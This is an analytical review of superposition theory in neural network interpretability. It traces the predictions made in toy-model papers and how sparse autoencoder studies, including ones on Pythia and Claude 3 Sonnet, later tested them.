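They were more definite about the first option. In the toy models, a penalty on hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. They expected something similar in real networks, with a "large performance cost" for a fixed number of neurons, because language models can produce facts about very obscure people, including some of the authors, whose names presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens. Giving features this rare their own neurons would hurt performance much more than storing them in superposition, which does little harm.

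A footnote adds an argument that reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss. Training settles on the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss, and the loss curve is flat at its minimum. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from that point, removing 1% of the superposition raises it only a hundredth as much as removing 10%.

In a comment on the original paper's web page, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported training toy models whose neurons were monosemantic, and concluded that "at least in some limits" this may not hurt performance. Schiefer was also an author of that paper. By May 2023, people working on the theory had put on record both the expectation that performance would suffer and the expectation that it might not, so neither outcome in a large model would have surprised all of them.

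The claim about mixture-of-experts models is the clearest forecast in the paper. In an ordinary network, every neuron uses computation on every input, even when its output is zero. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks at a time, so it can have many more neurons for about the same computation. In the extreme case, a network would run only the neurons that fire. It could then replace one neuron that handles five rare features with five separate neurons without using more computation, because usually no more than one would fire, and it would avoid the interference. Elhage and colleagues concluded that "we should expect MoE models to have less superposition". They derived this prediction from the theory, nobody seems to have known whether it was true, and it could have been wrong. But someone who had never heard of superposition might also expect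 a network with more neurons to have neurons that each handle fewer features.

In the same passage, they suggested that superposition explains why mixture-of-experts models had been less successful than people had hoped. Because that disappointment was already known, this explanation deserves much less credit than the forecast beside it.

Their claims about adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, are also a mixture. Without superposition, the toy model computes its output for the first feature using input weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can change many other features slightly and make the errors add up. Ignoring the ReLU, a change of total length δ across n other features can shift the output by δε√n. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shift is δ, the same as from changing the first feature directly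 by δ.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes toy models vulnerable to adversarial examples, using input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They then wrote that a "superposition maximalist" might claim superposition explains why adversarial examples exist in real networks, why the same ones often fool different networks, and why robust networks perform worse and may be easier to interpret. They cited papers from 2016 and 2019 for the claims about transfer between networks and interpretability, so these claims mostly explained findings that were already known. They were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition matters in practice and noted that there were good rival explanations. The new, testable claim is that vulnerability should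 rise and fall with superposition in real networks too.

### What they doubted and what they left open

The authors thought that superposition itself and the contrast between single-feature and polysemantic neurons would probably carry over to real networks, and that the link to adversarial examples might too. They were much less sure about the geometry and learning dynamics.

The geometry was the most striking result. They defined the share of a dimension that feature i gets as

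Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, and the five features of a pentagon get 2/5 each. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few such fractions, each of which corresponded to a regular shape. The researchers thought this seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was partly peculiar to their toy model. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave another reason for caution in a comment published with the first version. He had replicated the diagrams showing when features go into superposition, and they looked quite different with other activation functions.

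When features often occur together, the toy network tends to put them at right angles to one another, even if the network as a whole is in superposition. "Toy Models of Superposition" notes that if this held in real networks, researchers could ignore superposition when studying a narrow range of inputs. It also reports that the fraction of a dimension a feature occupies can jump suddenly during training, and suggests that the smooth loss curves of large models may consist of many small jumps. Researchers had already seen a few sudden changes of this kind in other networks.

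"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) left open whether a statistical test could detect superposition and how realistic its toy models were. It also left open whether superposition would disappear in large enough models, stay at a constant share of features, or even increase. A footnote says that as models grow, any particular feature should eventually get its own neuron, unless all features are equally important. But even an arbitrarily large model may keep a large fraction of its features in superposition, presumably because there are always rarer ones to add. This view is sensible, but it means that no later finding about scale can confirm or refute a prediction in the paper.

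### Statements from 2023

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 5 January 2023) extended the theory to memorization. The researchers trained a toy model with 10,000 features and two dimensions on limited amounts of data. With few training examples, the examples' hidden vectors formed a regular polygon and the feature directions were disordered. With many examples, five features formed a pentagon. In between, the error on new data rose before it fell. The researchers suggested that networks memorize by treating single examples as features, which would suit superposition because two memorized passages never occur together. They called this a "naive mechanistic theory", expected it to be too simple, and left open whether it applied to real models.

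The same month, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published a list of open problems, *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, which turned several toy-model results into questions about real language models. The best one concerns word order. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, needs each token's position all the time, so in the toy model's terms this information is both important and dense. Nanda inferred that position should get its own dimensions and asked whether it does. This prediction follows from the theory and could have failed, though he already knew that position takes up only about 6 to 20 of the 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2. He also thought that pairs of opposite directions were the toy-model geometry most likely to appear in a real model.

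Another problem on Nanda's list shows how hard it can be to get a definite prediction from the theory. It involves training a small language model with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Nanda wrote that superposition might go away, or that the model might learn extremely niche features and represent those in superposition too.

By May 2023 Anthropic had chosen dictionary learning as its main approach. The team admitted that its earlier experiments on real models had been inconclusive and that it didn't really know what a "feature" was. It hoped that a large, systematic study would either find superposition in real models or lead to "a significant update against this decoding approach". A failure would therefore have counted against the method rather than the superposition hypothesis. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had also tried their autoencoder on a small language model by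 then, without clear results. However, Anthropic's notes mention that Yun and colleagues had already used dictionary learning to recover many interpretable features from transformers.

The notes also discuss how to choose the size of a dictionary without splitting a true feature into several parts. One proposal was to add up the information needed to write down the dictionary and the activations of its units. On artificial data, dictionaries of the correct size gave the best trade-off between this total and the reconstruction error. The team wrote that finding the same pattern in real data would be "significant evidence" that real features exist. In another note, Chris Olah and Joshua Batson considered features that form a continuous range, such as the angle of a curve. Their toy network tended to split the range into separate units, but they described the results as extremely preliminary.

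The boldest claim of the period was about linearity, the first part of the theory's hard core. Li and colleagues had trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello. A small nonlinear network could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but a linear readout could not. Olah argued that the model might still represent the board linearly, using different features. Nanda then found that the model linearly represents whether a piece belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than its color. He called Olah's suggestion an informal preregistered prediction, though he wrote this after he had the result. The Anthropic team thought the result was perhaps the strongest evidence yet for linear representations from Popper's point of view. It provides little evidence about superposition, since the features could be linear without overlapping.

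After Bricken and colleagues published their results on a one-layer model in October 2023, anyone who expected dictionary learning to work on a larger model could extrapolate from those results.

### The dated record

"Asserted" in the table means the authors said what to expect, sometimes with a "likely" or "should". A conditional claim depends on an assumption they stated, and a speculative claim is one they marked as a guess. The date for Elhage and colleagues is that of the first version.

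| Claim | Earliest source | Wording | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding can recover overlapping meanings | Arora and colleagues, January 2016, for word vectors | Asserted | They reported it themselves |
| Some neurons are polysemantic | Elhage and colleagues, September 2022, as validation | Asserted | Yes, and it prompted the hypothesis |
| Clean and polysemantic neurons share layers | Same | Asserted | Yes |
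| InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in later layers because features there are rarer | Same | Conditional | The trend, but not the rarity |
| Early transformer MLP neurons are very polysemantic because their features are rare | Same | Conditional | The polysemanticity, but not the rarity |
| Sparse coding can find the features of a trained network | Same | Conditional | Partly, from word vectors |
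| Networks without superposition are possible but perform worse | Same | Asserted | Only in toy models |
| A small reduction in superposition is almost free | Same | Asserted | No |
| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | Same | Asserted | No |
| Superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability | Same | Speculative | The vulnerability, but not the link |
| Features that occur together are nearly at right angles | Same | Conditional | Only in toy models |
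| Features in real networks form regular shapes | Same | Speculative | Only in toy models |
| Smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps | Same | Speculative | A few sudden changes |
| Superposition fades, persists or grows with scale | Same | Open question | No |
| Networks memorize by storing examples in superposition | Henighan and colleagues, January 2023 | Speculative | Only in toy models |
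| Position gets its own dimensions in GPT-2 | Nanda, January 2023 | Conditional | Partly |
| Opposite pairs are the likeliest geometry in language models | Nanda, January 2023 | Speculative | Only in toy models |
| Monosemantic networks may perform just as well | Jermyn and colleagues, by May 2023 | Conditional | Only in toy models |
| The Othello model represents the board linearly | Olah, by May 2023, according to Nanda | Speculative | No, and the evidence pointed the other way |
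| A dictionary of the wrong size may split true features | Anthropic, May 2023 | Open question | No |
| The best trade-off between information and error reveals the number of features | Anthropic, May 2023 | Conditional | Only on artificial data |

Hardly any of these claims included a number. Elhage and colleagues did not say how much less superposition a mixture-of-experts model should have, or what size of performance loss would count as large, so people who later tested the claims had to set their own thresholds.

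## The forecast that sparse dictionaries would recover features

The program's most important forecast was also qualitative. If networks store features in superposition, a researcher who fits a large sparse dictionary to a network's activations should find meaningful directions that no single neuron represents. Researchers tested this four times between December 2022 and May 2024, first on artificial data and finally on Claude 3 Sonnet. They mostly succeeded, and most of the dispute since has been about how much their success shows.

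### What followed from the theory

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues spelled out what superposition implies about a layer's feature directions. The directions should be overcomplete, meaning that they outnumber the layer's dimensions. Only a few should be active at a time, and most should not match any single neuron. They published this derivation alongside the results it predicted, but Elhage and colleagues had already suggested the main idea, sparse coding, in September 2022.

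The theory doesn't imply that people will understand the directions, since a property can be useful to a network and mean nothing to a human. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder can find the directions.

| Part of the forecast | Does superposition imply it? | Would a rival view also lead one to expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The directions outnumber the dimensions | Yes | Not if features are only rotated away from the neurons |
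| Few features are active at a time | Yes | Yes, if rotated features are sparse |
| Most directions don't match a neuron | Yes | Yes, if features are rotated |
| People can interpret the directions | Only with an added assumption | Yes, if SAEs merely group similar inputs |
| The model uses the directions | Yes | Yes, if features are rotated |
| The method works on large models | No | No |

Only the prediction in the first row clearly distinguishes superposition from rotation. It is also the hardest to test, because the researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary has.

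### Artificial data with known features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran the first test at the AI safety company Conjecture. They chose 512 random feature directions in a space of 256 dimensions and generated artificial activations by adding up a few of them at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an SAE on the activations and checked how close its directions came to the true ones.

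With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered nearly all of the features. This worked across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries that had up to eight times as many units as there were features. The researchers reported "slight surprise". They and a couple of colleagues had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions, although a textbook already contained a proof that penalties of this kind can recover the right ones. The experiment could have failed, but a failure would have counted against SAEs rather than superposition theory, because the data were designed to be in superposition.

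The same report contains a riskier test. The researchers also trained SAEs on a small six-layer language model, where nobody knew the true features. To judge the results, they used the artificial data to work out three signs that a dictionary has the right size and penalty:

- Units that never fire start to appear once the dictionary has more units than there are features.
- The reconstruction error stays flat over a range of penalties and then jumps.
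- Dictionaries of different sizes agree best when the smaller one has the right size.

They wrote that the plots for the language model should look similar if the artificial data were a good model of real activations. The plots looked quite different. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead units in most layers, the error showed no clear peaks, and dictionaries of different sizes often found different features.

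They listed seven possible reasons. For example, the dictionaries might have been too small or poorly trained, or a real feature might be a spread of directions instead of a single one. Such repairs belong to the protective belt, and some were reasonable. One of the three later wrote that he had scaled the sparsity penalty in an unhelpful way and that he strongly suspected the language model SAEs were undertrained. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, because readers had made too much of it.

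### Two small language models

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. It focused mainly on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

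In the automated scoring, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a unit and wrote a description of it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the unit's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five units in one dictionary scored from −0.11, for a unit described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a unit that responded mainly to the number 5.

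The researchers compared SAE units with random directions, the coordinate axes of the residual stream, and the directions found by two older statistical methods. One of these, independent component analysis (ICA), finds directions whose activations are statistically independent, and it can't return more directions than there are dimensions. That makes it close to the method someone would choose if features were only rotated. In the early layers of the smaller model, the SAE units scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly better. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that later features might be easier to explain by their effects on the output, which their scoring method did not measure.

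The SAEs beat the method closest to the rotation view, at least in early layers. But the advantage doesn't seem to come from having more directions than dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries with fewer directions than dimensions, and their units were about as interpretable. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but almost any data are easier to approximate with more directions.

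The residual stream also has no neurons of its own, so it is a poor place to test whether features differ from neurons. In the MLP layers, many SAE units were more interpretable than the neurons, but a large number never fired. In one dictionary with twice as many units as the layer had neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score. Outside the early layers, the researchers could not reliably get an overcomplete set.

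### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues had more success with an MLP layer. They used a transformer with only one layer, trained their SAEs on more than a hundred times as much data as Cunningham and colleagues, and regularly reset units that had stopped firing. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 units, one per neuron, to 131,072. In the 4,096-unit dictionary they studied most closely, 168 units never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. This left 3,636 units, or about seven for every neuron.

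One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 units and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He scored 412 sets of examples from across the whole range of activations, to catch neurons that look monosemantic only at their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median set of examples from an SAE unit scored 12, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it rests on the judgment of one author.

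One unit fired mainly on Arabic script, which no single neuron isolated. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which this unit fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The neuron that tracked the unit most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found only one example of Arabic script. They had picked this unit because it was easy to check, but it was not unusual in lacking a matching neuron. Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a similar one-layer model and found that 4% of its units were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten. The other 92% were spread over more.

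The researchers also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The 4,096-unit dictionary kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%.

A one-layer model is a relatively easy test because the MLP affects the output almost linearly, which, as Bricken and colleagues noted, makes its features more likely to be linear directions. But they wrote that some of the features were "not what we expected to find." Dictionaries of moderate size had separate units for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics, and one of the larger ones had more than a hundred units for "the" in different contexts.

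### Claude 3 Sonnet

The expectation that SAEs would work on Sonnet, a large commercial model, was mostly an extrapolation from empirical results. Nobody had derived it from the theory. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had warned that the method might cost more than training the model itself, and ten months later Bricken and colleagues thought this was still possible. They were optimistic anyway, partly because of Cunningham's results and partly because of their own preliminary results on larger models.

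Templeton and colleagues trained their three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the SAE with 1 million units, about 2% of the units never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. That share rose to 35% in the SAE with 4 million units and 65% in the one with 34 million, which therefore had roughly 12 million live units. Some of the units counted as dead may represent very rare things.

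To check that the SAE hadn't just rediscovered neurons, the researchers compared each unit in a random sample from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled units, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also used Claude 3 Opus to write and test descriptions of 100 random units and 100 random neurons, and found the SAE units significantly more interpretable.

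The 82% figure is evidence against the idea that Sonnet's features are simply its neurons. It doesn't show whether the features overlap, because features that were only rotated relative to the neurons would also correlate weakly with any one neuron, and so would random directions.

The theory did not predict which concepts the units would represent. Some units responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. One unit fired on many kinds of programming error but not on a typo in ordinary English. These findings were impressive evidence about Sonnet, but a network without superposition could also have had such features.

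### Interpretable dictionaries before the toy model

The success was less surprising to anyone who had followed earlier work on dictionary learning. Arora and colleagues had already used the method on word vectors, and others had done so with a sparse autoencoder. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the inner layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. One of its co-authors, Bruno Olshausen, had used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond.

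They fitted one dictionary to the outputs of all the layers and examined what activated each direction most strongly. Some directions activated for one sense of a word, others for strings of adjectives or for measurements followed by a conversion, such as inches and then centimeters. They also tested the direction for "left" in the sense of departing as a classifier. At layer 4, it distinguished the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech.

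Yun and colleagues set up the method to find more directions than dimensions, although Bricken and colleagues later described the resulting dictionary as undercomplete. Either way, people knew by 2021 that sparse dictionaries could find interpretable directions inside a transformer. Someone who had read this paper but never seen the toy model would have had good reason to expect the same result in Pythia.

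This weakens the case for crediting the 2022 theory more than it weakens the case for superposition. Yun and colleagues started from the hypothesis that each activation is a "sparse linear superposition" of more basic elements, which is close to the theory's central claim. The toy model added an explanation of why training would produce such a representation. An interpretable dictionary supports that explanation only if a dictionary from an untrained network would be less interpretable.

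### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained model, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the distribution of the weights. An SAE trained on the shuffled model found many units for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The researchers could make little sense of other units, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

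In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the weights in three ways: resetting them to their values before training, drawing new values that matched the statistics of the trained weights, and drawing such values for all weights except the token embeddings, which kept their trained values. As a further control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding.

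They scored 100 units from each SAE by giving a language model a description of each unit and asking whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated it. Scores for the noise control were close to chance. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped. The gap between them was wider in the smallest models, as Bricken's result would suggest, and narrowed as the models grew. This is a problem for the Sonnet result, because comparing units with neurons can't show how much of the units' interpretability comes from training.

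A random network may do so well because text is already sparse, and a network can pass this sparsity on without learning anything. Suppose the vector entering a layer is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, with only a few of the strengths x₁, x₂, … above zero. Multiplying it by any matrix M gives

x₁(MW₁) + x₂(MW₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, so they are just as sparse. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a nonlinearity make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

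On this explanation, the random networks may contain superposition too, so the result doesn't refute the claim that trained networks store features in overlapping directions. In the toy model, though, training produces superposition because superposition lowers the loss. Since the random networks were never trained, the result undermines the use of an interpretable dictionary as evidence for that mechanism.

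The randomized models differed from the trained ones in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract, whereas units from the randomized models mostly activated on just one or a few tokens. The researchers were careful not to claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They originally titled their paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but later changed the title to fault the metrics.

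With chess, by contrast, Adam Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this work, think the difference comes from the data. A word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse structure in text tends to correspond to concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare. If Heap and colleagues are right, language was an unusually favorable place to try a sparse dictionary, so success there was less informative.

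### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models intact and randomized parts of the SAE. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder's weights. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They tested these baselines on the open models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

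The baselines closely matched fully trained SAEs, with an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90, for example. But these close matches come mainly from the third baseline, which could still learn a lot about the features. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in the Gemma layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

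The stricter baselines usually did worse. In one comparison, a trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for one with fixed directions and 60% for one with a fixed encoder. On a test of whether researchers could edit one fact without disturbing others, trained SAEs scored about 0.73 and those with fixed directions about 0.6. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Training the dictionary clearly helps, but less than readers of the earlier papers might have guessed.

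Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more worrying. It had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension, compared with two in Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's experiment. About 20 features were active at once. The researchers gave each SAE the correct sparsity and number of units. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as they presumably are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all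 of them among the most common.

The Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. They had a different design and were applied to a very different kind of data, so we can't infer from this experiment how many of Sonnet's features they found. But the experiment does show that an SAE can explain two-thirds of the variance and still miss nearly all the features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

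### Where the forecast was at risk

Superposition theory predicted in advance that dictionary learning would find interpretable directions, if we also assume that people can understand features. The prediction was fairly safe, since similar methods had already worked on BERT and researchers could adjust the method until it succeeded. Random networks also later passed some of the same tests. Bricken and colleagues tried several standard dictionary learning algorithms before settling on SAEs, guided partly by whether the features looked interpretable. Their blind comparison with neurons was still a fair test of whether SAE units are easier to understand, but it was a weaker test of superposition because they had chosen the method partly for producing interpretable features.

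The units' effects on the model's output are better evidence. An SAE is trained only on the activations, not on anything that happens afterward, so these effects are use-novel. If the units had merely reflected patterns in the text, there would have been no reason for them to push the output in a matching direction, but they generally did. Given a description of what activates a unit in the one-layer model, Claude could tell which tokens the unit makes more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. Holding the Arabic unit at a high value made the model produce Arabic script. In Sonnet, raising a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge, in a conversation where the unit would normally have been inactive. These tests could have failed, and they show that the model uses at least some of the directions.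 They support the first part of the hard core, that features are directions, but they would have come out the same way if those directions were only rotated.

Dictionaries from different models could also have disagreed, which would have counted against the forecast. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point and matched each dictionary unit to the most similar one from the other model. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They considered this surprising, but also what one would expect if models really contain a definite set of features. But both models had learned from the same text, so the dictionaries would presumably have shared some units even if the networks had merely passed on the text's structure.

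The boldest implication was that there is a definite set of features to find, larger than the number of dimensions, and the results gave this little support. The three signs that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had worked out didn't appear in their language model. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that "there is not a single correct way to decompose activation spaces". In May 2023 Anthropic's team had proposed an information total as a guide to the right dictionary size, but five months later Bricken and colleagues reported that it generally didn't track how interpretable or sparse the features were.

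When larger dictionaries kept splitting features into more specific ones, the team loosened the theory. They suggested that the "correct number of features" might matter less than it had seemed, or that asking for it might not be a well-posed question. That may be right, but it means that the size of a dictionary can no longer be evidence against superposition.

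## The forecast that models could be built without superposition

The options that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022 included searching for hidden features after training, as SAEs do, and training a network with no superposition while accepting worse performance. Researchers from the same group spent a good deal of time on the second approach and gave it up about a year later. This is the clearest case of anyone in the program withdrawing a forecast in print.

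### Why it looked possible

The hope of building models without superposition came from the toy models, which switched abruptly between giving a feature its own dimension and making it share one. Elhage and colleagues took this to mean that every model might be free of superposition under some conditions, so researchers could eliminate it instead of just reducing it. They thought the main risk was that such a model would perform badly, but even then it would be useful for research, because it could provide ground truth about features, which ordinary models don't.

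That last idea assumes that removing superposition would also line up each feature with a neuron, which later proved false. Without that alignment, the features aren't visible even in a model without superposition. The paper defines the two properties separately, but its discussion of remedies mostly treats them as one.

The group already had some experience of the cost. Three months earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had replaced the usual activation function of a transformer with

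SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. When each number is multiplied by its share, a vector like (4, 0, 0, 0), concentrated in one neuron, stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This shrinking discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

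With no other changes, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, restored the lost performance. In blind tests of the models with LayerNorm, people could quickly find an explanation for 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The researchers suspected that LayerNorm was amplifying small, spread-out activations, which allowed some superposition to remain.

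"Softmax Linear Units" said that the initial loss of performance from its new activation function was exactly what the superposition hypothesis would predict. When adding LayerNorm removed that loss, the paper explained this by superposition too. It did report some evidence of hidden features, but a new activation function can also hurt performance for more ordinary reasons, such as badly scaled activations, which the researchers had added LayerNorm to fix.

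That November, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) gave more reason for optimism. Its toy networks had to recover 512 sparse features compressed into 64 dimensions, using a layer of, for example, 1,024 neurons. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons and others had mostly monosemantic ones. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Starting the neurons with negative biases also produced monosemantic solutions fairly reliably.

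But these networks had twice as many neurons as features, so each feature could have its own neuron. When the researchers made the network sparse to reduce the compute the extra neurons required, it performed much worse. Even the most monosemantic networks had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons.

### One neuron and four features

By May 2023 Anthropic's team had decided that solutions to superposition would not be "extremely low-hanging fruit". In October Bricken and colleagues went further and called the architectural approach "more fundamentally non-viable". They had tried several ways of making a model's activations sparse, including allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic. They reported no model sizes, losses or neuron counts for these runs, so the argument rests mainly on a small example.

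Suppose a model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines which token comes next. The model outputs a probability for each token. Its loss is cross-entropy, the same loss that language models learn from, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

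If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss on a quarter of inputs. On the rest, it spreads its prediction over three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower average loss, even though the model never predicts a token with certainty.

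The toy models of 2022 used squared error instead. In the same example, the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. With two candidates left, the best guess is ½ for each, and the squared error is (½)² + (½)² = ½. With three left, the best guess is ⅓ for each, and the squared error is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔, but three are left on only three-quarters of inputs, so the average is again ½.

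| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A only | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last two rows have the same squared error, but the monosemantic neuron has the lower error when A matters more than the other features. If errors on A's token count double, firing on A alone still gives an error of 0.50, while firing on A and B gives 0.625. The toy models weighted features by importance in this way. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) likewise found, in another toy model, that the most important features had dimensions to themselves while less important ones shared. Experiments like these were therefore very unlikely to reveal the problem.

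The problem gets worse with more features. A model might have 1,000 equally common features and 100 neurons, with exactly one neuron firing on each input. If 99 neurons each fire for one feature and the last fires for the other 901, the cross-entropy is 0.901 × ln 901, or about 6.1. If every neuron fires for ten features, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. The squared error is 0.9 in both cases.

The example assumes that the features are about equally common. If A occurred in half of all inputs and the other three split the rest equally, a neuron for A alone would give a loss of 0.55, while a neuron for both A and B would give 0.61. So cross-entropy can produce single-feature neurons for common features, but it favors combining rare features in one neuron, and language seems to have a great many rare features.

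### What polysemantic neurons are evidence for

Whether the neuron in the example is free of superposition depends on the definition. In the 2022 paper, features are in superposition whenever their directions are linearly dependent, which is true of any two features that share one neuron. Bricken and colleagues must have meant something narrower, in which the network can still distinguish the features. Shi and colleagues make this explicit by requiring that a specified decoder can recover the features. The neuron that fires on A and B gives the same output for both, so it fails this test, and no dictionary could separate them afterward.

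Under the narrower definition, polysemantic neurons are much weaker evidence for superposition than they seemed in 2022. The theory explains the many polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's later layers by saying that features there are rarer, and this explanation is also less convincing now. Classifiers, too, are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, and a neuron devoted to one rare feature does little to reduce it, so we would expect the same trend from pooling without superposition.

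*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even when a network has plenty of neurons for all its features. Before training, a network's weights are random, so one neuron may happen to respond more strongly than any other neuron to two unrelated features. Regularization, a penalty that keeps weights or activations small, can favor sparse activations during training, and so can noise in the neurons. That neuron's lead over the others then grows, and it can end up representing both features.

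In a layer of m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same strongest neuron. Since n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a network with 256 features and 4,096 neurons should have about eight such collisions. In the simplest version of the model, a collision survives training only if the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, which happens about half the time. That leaves about four polysemantic neurons in a layer with sixteen times as many neurons as features. The calculation assumes that features never occur together. If they did, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them.

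Shi and colleagues note that these results establish the mechanism only in stylized settings, though Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models. Jermyn's networks provide similar evidence, since some had mostly polysemantic neurons even though they had more neurons than features and polysemanticity gave them no advantage in loss.

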